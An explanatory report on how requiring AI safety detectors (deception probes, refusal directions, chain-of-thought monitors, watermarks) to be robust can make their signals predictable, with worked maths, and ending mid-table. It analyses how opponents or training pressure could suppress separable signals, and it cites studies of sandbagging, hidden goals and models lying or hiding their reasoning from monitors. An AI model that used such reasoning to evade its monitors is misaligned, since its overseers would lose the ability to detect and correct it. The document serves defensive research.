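# When making an AI safety signal robust makes its location predictable

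## What a safety signal is and why its location matters

Developers of large language models run automatic detectors to catch lying, sabotage, hidden tampering and other unwanted behaviour. Each detector reads something measurable, such as a number computed inside the model, a line of the model's written reasoning, or a statistical trace left by tampering. A safety signal is any such feature that a defence relies on. A good signal has to keep working when circumstances change, because no developer can collect examples of every situation a model will meet. This requirement leaves the developer fewer signals to choose from, and people outside the company can often guess what the requirement is.

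A developer might train a lie detector on false answers about geography but want it to catch false answers about science and history too. The detector then cannot depend on words such as "river" or "capital", and anyone who knows the developer's aim can work that out without seeing the detector. *Rift* (2026) reports almost exactly this experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A detector trained on geography lies ranked every lie about science and history above every honest answer, so it was not relying on the topic. It may instead have learned to recognise the template that the lies in all three subjects shared, which is nearly as shallow a cue. *Rift* acknowledges this possibility. Requiring a detector to work across topics prevents it from relying on topic words, but it can still rely on a shared template.

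### Signals inside a model and in its text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, that is usually thousands of numbers long. A direction is a unit vector in the same space. Researchers often find that the component of an activation along some direction correlates with a concept such as truth.

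A linear probe is a simple classifier that exploits this. It multiplies each component of the activation *h* by a weight, adds the results and raises a flag if the sum *w·h* passes a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes two ordinary ways of choosing the weights. Logistic regression fits them to labelled examples. The mass-mean probe subtracts the average activation on honest responses from the average on deceptive ones, so *w* = *μ*(deceptive) − *μ*(honest) and no fitting is needed.

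We look inside a model because its words alone may not show whether it is lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts the definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. By this definition, a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) constructed a clear case in which two models both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one of them had the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest. No one reading the transcripts could have told the two denials apart, but a probe reading the models' activations did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995.

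AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks cases backwards. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), for example, a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of falsehood.

This report also uses four other terms. Refusal means that a model declines a request, usually because its developer trained it to. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction, called the refusal direction, can control it. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which a second model, called a monitor, can read. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer repeatedly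 generates inputs designed to make the model err and adds them to the training data with the correct labels (NIST, the US standards institute, 2025). This makes the model harder to fool, but often less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### The argument in four steps

A robustness requirement lists the changes under which a signal must keep working, such as new topics, paraphrase, further training or deliberate attack.

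1. The requirement excludes every signal that changes under the listed conditions.
2. Few signals remain.
3. An outsider can work out which ones remain without seeing the detector.
4. An opponent who knows the place can evade the detector more cheaply.

Each step can fail while the others hold. The exclusion in step 1 is close to true by definition for the detector the developer asked for, but the detector they actually got may be different. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct playing deceptive roles, then tested it on insider trading and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Its AUROC was only 0.706 on one of the insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. The components it weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the role-play data. Such a detector is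 not robust, and an outsider who reasoned from the requirement would look for it in the wrong place.

The evidence is mixed on whether few signals remain. Yoo and Skapars broke the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and searched for a subset that carried over to new scenarios. When labelled examples from those scenarios guided the search, they needed only 8 to 15 components on average. A probe restricted to these components gained more than 0.2 in AUROC on each of the two hard sets and performed nearly as well as one trained on the new scenarios.

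In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) report a much larger count. They trained a probe for deception, deleted the direction it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 usable directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. But all of those directions came from one kind of data, arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions. The number that would still work in other scenarios is unknown and could be far smaller.

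A developer can also decline to ask for so much. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved on their baseline by 0.032 in AUROC. Picking the best probe for each kind of deception, with hindsight, improved on it by 0.108. Insisting on one signal for everything has a price in accuracy, and several narrower detectors avoid some of the narrowing. (The next section treats the narrowing formally.)

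The outsider's inference in step 3 is easiest if different models come to resemble one another, because the outsider can then study a model of their own. Most of the evidence on this concerns image classifiers. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that adversarial training led networks of different designs to ignore largely the same changes in an image. Another group proposed in the same year that all robust models for a given task end up highly similar. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested that idea more widely. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the models' internal representations grew more alike as robustness increased. Two other datasets showed no clear trend, and the models' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as the models became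 more robust. Convergence therefore occurs in some settings, but an outsider could not count on it.

Knowing what sort of feature a detector must use is also far from knowing its coordinates. The inference that the lie detector uses "something more abstract than the topic" is correct but of little practical help. Yoo and Skapars give some idea of how far reasoning can go. They asked a language model to describe each of the 100 components from examples and judge which would carry over, without any data from the new scenarios. Its choice of 19 components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider trading but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The examples it was given were sorted by the monitored model's activations, which a person without access to that model would lack.

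### Required and separable signals

The last step, that knowing the signal's location makes evasion easier, depends on how the signal relates to the behaviour it indicates. A signal is required if removing it also removes the behaviour, and separable if someone can change or remove it while the behaviour continues.

Written reasoning is the standard candidate for a required signal. Suppose a model can carry out a long piece of sabotage only by writing out its plan. Even if everyone knows that a monitor reads the chain of thought, the model cannot use that knowledge to evade the monitor, because leaving out the plan means giving up the sabotage. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of monitoring a fragile opportunity for AI safety. It is fragile partly because the requirement depends on what the model can do without writing. *A Concrete Roadmap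 towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for methods to measure which dangerous capabilities models have without their chain of thought. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent gains in what models can do without writing already cast doubt on the future of such monitoring. A signal that is required in one generation of models can therefore become separable in the next. Even a model that must write out its reasoning could in principle do so in a form that humans and other models cannot follow.

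An instruction to lie leaves a trace that is separable from the deception itself. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares responses from models instructed to deceive with deceptive responses that arose without such an instruction. The detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00, but on spontaneous deception its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72. Much of what the detector had learned was evidently the trace of the instruction, which is absent from spontaneous deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that detecting deception and controlling it do not always go together.

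An opponent who learns the location of a separable signal can alter it without compromising their own aims. If the behaviour requires the signal, the opponent must still either abandon the behaviour or accept detection. Real signals probably fall between these extremes, so the useful measure is how much less effective the behaviour becomes when an opponent suppresses the signal.

This property is different from robustness. A signal may survive every change of topic and wording a developer can think of and still be easy to remove on purpose, because innocent changes aren't targeted at it. The argument therefore depends heavily on which changes the requirement covers. If they include attack by someone who knows where the detector looks, step 1 excludes separable signals, and step 4 has few signals left to apply to. The argument is strongest against requirements that cover innocent changes but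 not attacks, which is how developers test most probes for generalisation.

### Three opponents

How much a predictable location matters also depends on who is trying to evade the detector. A user who controls only the inputs sees neither the weights nor the activations and has to infer the location, so predictability reveals more to this user than to other attackers. But the user can influence activations only through text, and may know roughly where a detector is without being able to use that knowledge to evade it.

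Someone who holds the weights can run labelled examples through the model and measure where the signals lie, so they do not need to infer their location from the robustness requirement. They can also change the model. A downloaded copy does not include a detector that the developer runs on its own servers, so the defences that matter against this opponent are those built into the model, such as refusal.

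The remaining opponent is a training process that rewards whatever lowers the detector's score. It works without knowledge or intention, making small changes to the model and keeping those that increase the reward, so it doesn't matter whether the signal's location is predictable. Separability matters a great deal, because training may remove a separable signal more easily than it removes the behaviour. Developers can create this opponent by accident. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to numerous incidents in which the training of frontier models unintentionally put pressure on the chain of thought.

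Using a detector during training does not always make it less reliable. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* combines developers' preferences about responses with a lie detector during training. It compares a frozen probe, which keeps its weights and reads the original model, with a probe retrained on the changed model's activations. The two agreed within error. Cooney and colleagues found that probes did much worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie. They left training directly against the detectors as an important next step.

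### Why a location is not a key

A developer who hopes to deal with all this by keeping the detector's location secret faces a long-standing objection from cryptographers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to defences in machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an opponent cannot extract it by querying the system.

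A location forced by a robustness requirement fails the first condition. If the location leaks, the developer cannot simply move the detector, because the requirement ruled out the other places. Leaks are also realistic. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) mentions insiders who pass on a model and adversaries who recover one from a device.

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* explains that a cipher's secrecy comes entirely from the opponent's uncertainty about which key the sender chose, so a system with only one possible key has no secrecy. The same reasoning gives a rough measure of how unpredictable a detector's direction is. If a developer picked one of a hundred equally good directions at random, an opponent would face less than seven bits of uncertainty (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6). By comparison, a simple substitution cipher has 26! possible keys,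 or about 88 bits, and Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough in principle to solve it.

A detector's location can serve as a secret key when the defender creates the signal instead of finding it. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector for manipulated images that monitors a randomly chosen subset of a network's activations. The defender trains the network to suit that choice and can choose again after an attack. Watermarks, which a later section covers, similarly use a secret key to hide a planted signal. Developers can't choose where the signals for lying and refusal are, because those signals arise in training and have to be read where they are. For these, only a required signal satisfies the principle, and it needs no key because an opponent gains nothing by knowing its location.

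## How a robustness requirement narrows the choice of signal

The narrowing is easiest to follow in a small linear model. Suppose that the average activation in bad cases differs from the average in good cases by a vector *μ*, and that every component also carries independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. A linear probe with weights *w* scores a random bad case higher than a random good one by *w·μ* on average, and the variance of that gap is 2|*w*|². The AUROC is the chance that the gap is positive:

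AUROC = Φ( *w·μ* / (√2 |*w*|) )

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. If conditions never changed, the best weights would be *w* = *μ*, which gives the mass-mean probe of the previous section.

Now suppose the robustness requirement covers a shift that may reverse the difference in some components and leaves the others alone. Call the unstable part of the difference *μ*ᵤ and the stable part *μ*ₛ, and split the weights in the same way. The worse of the two outcomes, shift or no shift, is then

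worst-case AUROC = Φ( (*w*ₛ·*μ*ₛ − |*w*ᵤ·*μ*ᵤ|) / (√2 |*w*|) )

Any weight on an unstable component makes |*w*| larger and cannot raise the numerator, so the best detector gives those components no weight. On the stable components, it sets *w*ₛ = *μ*ₛ, up to scale. In this model, the requirement leaves exactly one best direction, and anyone who knows *μ* and the list of shifts can calculate it.

Take *μ* = (3, 2, 1, 1) and a shift that reverses the first two components.

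| Detector | AUROC before the shift | AUROC after the shift | Distance from class mean to threshold, before the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four components, *w* = (3, 2, 1, 1) | 0.997 | 0.02 | 1.94 |
| Last two components, *w* = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The full detector's AUROC starts at Φ(√15/√2) ≈ 0.997. After the shift, its average gap is −9 − 4 + 1 + 1 = −11, so its AUROC falls to Φ(−11/√30) ≈ 0.02, and it ranks the good case above the bad one in about 98% of pairs. The narrow detector's AUROC stays at Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

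The last column shows what the narrow detector loses. With the threshold halfway between the two class means, the distance from either mean to the threshold is √15/2 ≈ 1.94 for the full detector and √2/2 ≈ 0.71 for the narrow one. Noise alone carries 24% of cases across the threshold with the narrow detector, compared with under 3% with the full one, and an opponent needs to move a case a shorter distance to get it across. This loss comes from discarding the two most informative components, so it would be just as large if nobody could guess which components the detector used.

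How much the requirement narrows the choice of signal depends on how severe the listed shifts are. If the shift could halve the first two differences but never reverse them, the best worst-case weights would be (1.5, 1, 1, 1), with a worst-case AUROC of about 0.95. The original four-component detector would have a worst-case AUROC of 0.94 without any adjustment. A developer who lists only mild shifts therefore gives up almost nothing, and an outsider can rule out very few signals from the list. A component drops out completely only when its difference can vanish or reverse.

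Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a more general version of this result. They consider predicting a number from several variables across several tasks, and assume that some subset of the variables relates to the target in the same way in every task. The predictor that uses only this subset has the smallest worst-case squared error over all future tasks that preserve the relationship. Nobody can use training data to check that a future task will preserve it, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no non-trivial guarantee is possible without an assumption of this kind. For a safety detector, the robustness requirement serves as that assumption, because it states the developer's guess about what will stay the same.

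A worst-case guarantee may look too cautious for everyday use, so the paper also compares average performance. In its example, one extra variable is an effect of the target, and the strength and sign of that effect vary at random between tasks. If the effect averages zero, ignoring the variable gives lower average error on new tasks than pooling all the data. If the average is not zero, ignoring the variable gives lower error only when the effect varies enough between tasks. So a developer who cares about average performance and expects little variation has a reason to keep the unstable signal.

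The stable set also doesn't always determine which detector is best. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a condition on the causal relations between variables under which the whole stable set is the best worst-case choice. When the condition fails, a subset may be better, and the developer has to find it by comparing the subsets' worst-case losses. An outsider who had worked out the stable set would then still have to choose among its subsets.

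### Finding the stable components

The worked example assumes that the developer knows which components are stable. In practice, the developer has to learn this by comparing environments, which are data sets collected under different conditions. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed almost the same model. Its features are Gaussian, with averages that flip sign with the label. Some of these averages are fixed across environments, and others can vary. The most accurate classifier for any single environment uses both kinds of feature, but the best classifier under arbitrary shifts, which they call the optimal invariant predictor, uses only those with fixed averages.

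Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to find those fixed features by looking for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that in the linear case, even with unlimited data, the method succeeds only if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, its solution relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only unstable features has a lower training error than the invariant one. The worked example, with two unstable components, would need at least three environments, and an activation with thousands of unstable components would need thousands. Yoo and Skapars trained their deception probe in only one environment, role-play data.

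The problem is worse when the features are non-linear functions of the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that is nearly identical to the invariant one on the training distribution and nearly optimal under the method's objective, but has almost zero accuracy when the unstable correlations reverse. A developer who tested it only on data like the training data would wrongly believe it met the requirement.

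More varied environments can reduce the number needed. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) works towards guarantees for which the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. It assumes that the whole pattern of correlations among unstable features differs between environments, whereas an earlier analysis let those features vary only in overall spread. It uses the same test as the worked example, in which each training environment has a counterpart where the averages of the unstable features have the opposite sign.

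Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, express the same point through a quantity *γ*, which measures how differently the environments disturb the unstable features. If *γ* is zero, the stable part can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. Above zero, and provided the environments disturb every unstable direction, the number of examples needed in each environment grows in proportion to

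*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E* *γ*²)

for a stable subspace of *k* dimensions among *d*, and *E* environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, while doubling their diversity divides the number by four. A few very different environments can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

Even when the data fully determine a unique stable direction, finding it can take too long to be practical. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems in which the stable subspace is a single direction. Exhaustive search would find it from a moderate number of examples but would take exponential time, and any fast method would contradict an unproved assumption about how hard a related search problem is. Because this is a worst-case result that depends on that assumption, it does not show that the search is this hard in real activations.

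The difficulty of finding a stable direction affects the developer as well as the outsider who, in step 3 of the argument, works out where the detector's signal must be. If the direction is too hard to find, the developer does not have it either, and the detector they deploy probably relies partly on unstable components. If the developer found it by a practical method, an outsider with similar data and the same kind of access could use the same method. The difficulty therefore keeps outsiders from locating the signal mostly in cases where it has also made the detector less robust. The exception is a developer with much more varied data than anyone else, who can find a stable direction that others cannot.

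### How much easier the direction is to guess

A simple measure of predictability is how close a random guess comes to the detector's direction. Suppose an outsider knows that this direction lies in a *k*-dimensional space and picks a unit vector in that space uniformly at random. The squared cosines between the guess and any *k* perpendicular axes of the space add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, 1/*k*. The detector's direction can be one of these axes, so its expected squared cosine with the guess is also 1/*k*.

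An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 components, so a direction guessed at random in the whole space has an expected squared cosine of about 0.0002 with the signal's direction. The deception probes of the previous section carried over to new scenarios with at most about 15 components on average. In 15 dimensions, the expected squared cosine is 0.067, which is 273 times as large. The typical cosine is 1/64 in the whole space and about 1/4 in 15 dimensions.

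Moving an activation along the guessed direction changes the detector's reading by the distance moved times the cosine between the guess and the detector's direction. In 4,096 dimensions, crossing a margin of 0.71 with a typical guess requires moving the activation about 45 units. The noise vector is about 64 units long, so a disturbance of that size would probably wreck whatever the model was doing. In 15 dimensions, the typical movement is about 2.7 units. Half of all guesses point the wrong way in either case, but trying both signs takes little extra effort.

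The figure of 1/*k* applies to someone who knows only the subspace. Someone who also knew which components varied most, or had a rough idea of *μ*, would do better than a random guess. Someone with the wrong subspace could do much worse, and having the right one requires knowing 15 vectors in the monitored model's coordinates.

As the previous section noted, someone who holds the weights can measure the direction instead of guessing it. In the linear model, with *n* labelled examples of each class, the difference between the two sample averages estimates *μ* with a total squared error of about 2*k*/*n*. For a weak signal with |*μ*|² = 2, the squared cosine between the estimate and *μ* reaches one half when *n* is about equal to *k*, which means about 4,100 examples of each class in the full space and about 15 in the narrow one. Needing a few thousand fewer examples matters little to someone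 who can run the model as often as they like.

Predictability therefore matters mainly against opponents who cannot average the model's activations. Such an opponent might still have a different model and hope that the two work alike.

### Robust image classifiers

Researchers have trained many image classifiers to different degrees of robustness, so these steps can be tested on real networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares 18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. A network's robustness here is the share of test images it still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter every number slightly.

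For each network and class, they studied what they call the perceptual manifold. For the class "cat", it is the set of all possible images that the network labels as a cat with more than 90% confidence. It includes real photographs of cats and also a vast number of images in which no person would see a cat. To estimate how many dimensions the set occupies, they sampled images from it and computed the participation ratio of the variances *λ* along the sample's principal directions:

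participation ratio = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*²

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and *D* if the variance is spread equally over *D* directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because the first direction has most of the variance.

For a standard network with no robustness to attack, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, so changing an image in almost any direction led to further images that the network confidently called cats. The ratio was about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. The decline was uneven. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class. On ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 numbers, a standard network's manifolds occupied more than 130,000 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images, and the ratio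 again fell as robustness rose.

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link geometrically. If the "cat" set fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog lies close to some image that the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified model where the set is a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 when *d* is small to about 50 when *d* is the full 3,072. In their measurements, the squared distance from a random image to the manifold also fell, from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones.

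This counts against step 4. The networks with the smallest manifolds were the hardest to fool, but both properties resulted from training for robustness, not from training for small manifolds.

But the set of images that a classifier *accepts* differs from the set of signals that it *uses*. In the worked example, the narrow detector uses two components instead of four, but the activations it flags fill half of the space either way. A classifier accepts a low-dimensional set by checking an image in many directions at once, which might take more signals. So the result shows that not every kind of narrowing makes a system easier to evade, but it doesn't show that a detector with few signals to choose from is safe. It may even suggest a remedy, requiring a case to look normal in many respects before letting it pass.

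The same networks are little help to an outsider trying to carry out step 3. Salvatore and colleagues measured how far the networks' main directions of variation overlap with those of natural photographs, and found the overlap only slightly better than chance, even for the most robust networks. An outsider who chose coordinates by expecting the two to match, since natural photographs are what a robust network should have learned to recognise, would have done little better than the random guesser of the previous subsection.

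In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) narrowed the choice in a way closer to the worked example. They placed a linear projection in front of a classifier and compared ordinary principal components, which combine every pixel, with sparse ones, which each use only a few pixels. On handwritten digits and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the classifiers with sparse projections lost accuracy more slowly under strong attacks and remained competitive on unaltered images.

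Their theory also explains when narrowing helps. For a linear classifier on top of the projection, the largest change to an image that is certain to leave the decision unchanged is

safe distance = margin / length of the combined weight vector

The margin is the score's distance from the threshold before any attack. Steunou and colleagues conclude that setting weights to zero increases the safe distance because it shortens the weight vector, but this holds only if the margin shrinks by a smaller factor. Removing a component that carries noise and no signal does not change the average margin, so the safe distance increases. Removing the first two components in the worked example cuts the margin from 7.5 to 1 but the weight vector's length only from 3.87 to 1.41, so the safe distance falls from 1.94 to 0.71. The components that a robustness requirement excludes are often highly informative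 under ordinary conditions, as these two are, so a developer cannot count on the safe distance increasing.

### Whether robust networks converge

An outsider's own model is a useful guide only if it relies on the same features as the monitored one. This is hard to measure because features tend to occur together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) describes one network that recognises cats by their ears and another that recognises them by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two networks respond to the same images and score as very similar when their activations are compared in the usual way, even though they use different features.

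Jones and colleagues separated the features by image inversion. They start with a picture of, for example, a toucan and adjust it until the first network represents it internally as it represents a particular photograph of a cat. If that network uses only tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail. The second network, which uses ears, does not respond because the image has no cat ears. Across nine network designs trained on ImageNet, the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted images.

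However, similarity on inverted images rose as the networks became more robust. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) concluded in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations regardless of their design. If that held for every part of every kind of model, step 3 would be easy.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* compares pairs of networks that differ only in their random starting weights. It scores how far one network is unaffected by input changes that don't affect the other, with 1 meaning completely. Two standard networks scored about 0.6, and two adversarially trained ones about 0.93. The usual comparison of activations didn't show this difference, since it rated both pairs above 0.93. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023)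 reports that adversarial training also makes networks that learned from labels more similar to networks that learned by comparing images with one another.

One reason, proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), is that features that survive small alterations are more likely to reflect real properties of the data, which are the same for every network. Fragile features are numerous, and each network may learn a different selection of them. The paper tests this with images altered so that the only useful features left are those one robust network relies on. If a second network classifies these images well, it must be using much the same features.

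The score of 0.93 for this agreement is an average over images that the researchers did not choose for their difficulty. But when they selected images to expose differences between the two networks in a pair, the shared invariance fell below 0.1 for both the robust and the standard pair. Two robust networks can therefore ignore nearly all the same changes in ordinary use and still differ sharply on inputs chosen to separate them.

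Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks agree less in their predictions on ordinary photographs. They repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity, so the results did not depend on the one that Jones and colleagues had used. On inverted images, however, the networks' representations and predictions both became more alike with robustness. This held for their other data sets as well as ImageNet, which suggests that robust networks do extract similar features from an image.

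They traced the disagreement on ordinary photographs to the last layer, which turns the features into a decision. When they replaced that layer in the robust ImageNet networks with a new linear one, trained by the same simple method on the unchanged features, the new classifiers agreed with one another more than the original ones had, but were less accurate and less robust. This result is relevant to safety detectors because a linear probe is also a layer of this kind, added to a finished network. Developers who fit probes by a standard method to models with similar features may end up with detectors that behave alike. An unusual method or unusual training data may be one of the few ways to make a probe differ from what others would expect.

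Even when two models have similar features, an outsider doesn't know where those features lie in the monitored model. All four measures count two representations as identical if one is a rotated copy of the other. A direction in the outsider's model therefore corresponds to some direction in the monitored model, but finding out which one requires activations from both. This hardly matters for an opponent who acts only through inputs, since both models take the same inputs. *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that one slightly robust network may give insight into the features of every non-robust network trained on the same kind of data.

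So image classifiers converge more in the features they extract than in the decisions they make. Language models may be different. A later section covers the evidence on whether adversarial training concentrates refusal in fewer directions.

### When the requirement excludes the real signal

The stable components so far have been genuine but weak signals. A requirement can also be so broad that it excludes the feature that defines the behaviour and leaves only a stand-in for it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed this for image classifiers. The paper describes a classifier as too sensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer hasn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes.

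Developers usually define the changes that a classifier must ignore by their size, for example "any alteration of up to 0.4 in the brightness of each pixel". But size is a poor guide to whether an image's meaning has changed. Slightly rotating a handwritten 3 changes many pixel values and leaves it a 3, while altering only 20 pixels can turn it into a 5. If the permitted size is below the smallest change that alters the meaning, the classifier may still misclassify images with larger harmless changes. If it is above, the classifier must give the wrong answer for some images whose meaning has changed. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a measure of distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

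A lie detector could have the same problem. Suppose a developer wants it to withstand paraphrase, and so requires it to give the same verdict when any single word in a statement changes. Only one word differs between "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is unsafe", so a detector that fully met the requirement would give a lie and its correction the same verdict.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the effect by altering handwritten digits within fixed limits until people read them as different digits, and recording how often various networks' labels matched the new readings. On one set of altered images, an undefended network matched the human readings 80% of the time, and five defended networks between 27% and 58%. Networks trained to withstand larger changes did worse. One defence came with a mathematical proof that the network would keep its original, correct label for 87% of test images under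 any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was valid, but the network also kept its original label when the change had made that label wrong. It matched human readings on only 63% of 100 automatically altered images within that limit, and on 12% of 50 images altered by hand.

Tramèr and colleagues use a model that resembles the worked example to explain how such a network can score well on normal tests. One feature has the value +½ or −½, and its sign is the correct answer. A second feature has the value +1 or −1. Its sign nearly always matches the first feature's in the data that the developer collected, but hardly more often than chance in the world at large. If the classifier must withstand changes of up to 0.99 in every feature, it can't rely on the first, because a change of just over ½ can reverse its sign. It can still use the second, because a change of 0.99 is too small to reverse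 that one. A classifier that uses only the second feature passes nearly every test on the developer's data, with or without an attack, but doesn't respond to the thing it was meant to detect.

Handwritten digits contain features of this second kind, such as the number of bright pixels. In principle, this number is a very weak indicator of whether a digit is an 8, but in the standard collection, where all the digits are centred and cleaned up in the same way, it predicts an 8 fairly well and is hard to disturb.

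The first feature is a required signal and the second is a separable one. The previous section noted that a requirement which covers informed attack should exclude separable signals. This holds if the developer defines the attack by its purpose, which is to keep the behaviour and remove the signal. If they define it by the size of the change, the requirement can instead favour a separable signal, because such a signal is so hard to disturb by accident. An outsider could predict the result in both cases, but the prediction would help them only in the second.

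Tramèr and colleagues tried to remedy this by using prior knowledge about which features should not matter. In the two-feature model, the developer could randomise the second feature in the training data, so that only the first predicts the answer. The classifier then cannot meet the excessive requirement, and the conflict becomes visible during training. On the real digits, they added small rotations and shifts to the training images. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, although those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended network. The remedy also requires the developer to know in advance which of the stable features are stand-ins, and no robustness requirement contains that information.

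## Watermarks: how a secret key can hide a robust signal

Designers of watermarks met this problem in the 1990s. A watermark is a hidden mark that someone adds to a picture, a recording or a text to recognise it later, for example to prove ownership or to show that a model produced it. The mark has to be invisible, and it has to survive ordinary handling such as compression. These aims conflict because compression saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice, so a mark hidden in that detail is among the first things lost.

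Many early designers put their marks in details that viewers barely notice, such as the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness. Cox, Kilian and colleagues argued for the opposite choice in *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia* (1996) and developed the idea in a longer paper, *Secure Spread Spectrum Watermarking for Multimedia* (1997). They treat a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the main shapes to fine ones that carry small detail. A coefficient measures each pattern's strength. Compression mostly alters the coefficients of the fine patterns, so a robust mark has to go into the coefficients that matter most to a viewer.

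This reveals the mark's general location, since anyone who knows that the mark must survive compression can repeat the reasoning. But an opponent can do little with this knowledge, because destroying the mark takes large changes to the coefficients the picture depends on, and these ruin the picture first. The mark is therefore a required signal, except that the opponent wants to preserve the picture's value instead of a behaviour.

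A patent on the method, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, reports that its watermarks survived compression at a quality setting of 5%, while those of a rival scheme that used middle frequencies survived only down to about 50%. The inventors made this comparison themselves, but the result is what one would expect from their reasoning.

### How a key separates the region from the pattern

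Placing the mark in the important coefficients protects it only while the owner's exact changes stay secret. Those changes are small enough to cause no visible damage, so an opponent who knew them could reverse them just as harmlessly. A key keeps the changes secret in four steps.

1. **Key.** The owner picks a secret random number, for example one of 128 bits.
2. **Pattern.** A pseudorandom generator stretches the key into a long sequence of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, which looks random to anyone without the key.
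3. **Embedding.** The owner adds *a·x*ᵢ to the *i*-th of the *n* chosen coefficients, where the strength *a* is too small for the change to be visible.
4. **Correlation test.** Given a suspect copy, the owner subtracts the original picture to get differences *d*ᵢ, generates the pattern again from the key, and computes the score *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*d*ₙ. A high score indicates the mark.

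The patent suggests a pattern of about 1,000 normally distributed numbers. It advises against a pattern of plus and minus ones, which is weaker when several people combine their differently marked copies. The example below still uses plus and minus ones to keep the arithmetic easy, with eight coefficients and a strength of 3. The suspect copy contains some compression noise.

| Original | Pattern from the key | Marked | Suspect copy | Difference from original | Difference × right pattern | Difference × a wrong pattern |
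|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +1 | 123 | 125 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −95 | −1 | −98 | −99 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| 80 | −1 | 77 | 81 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
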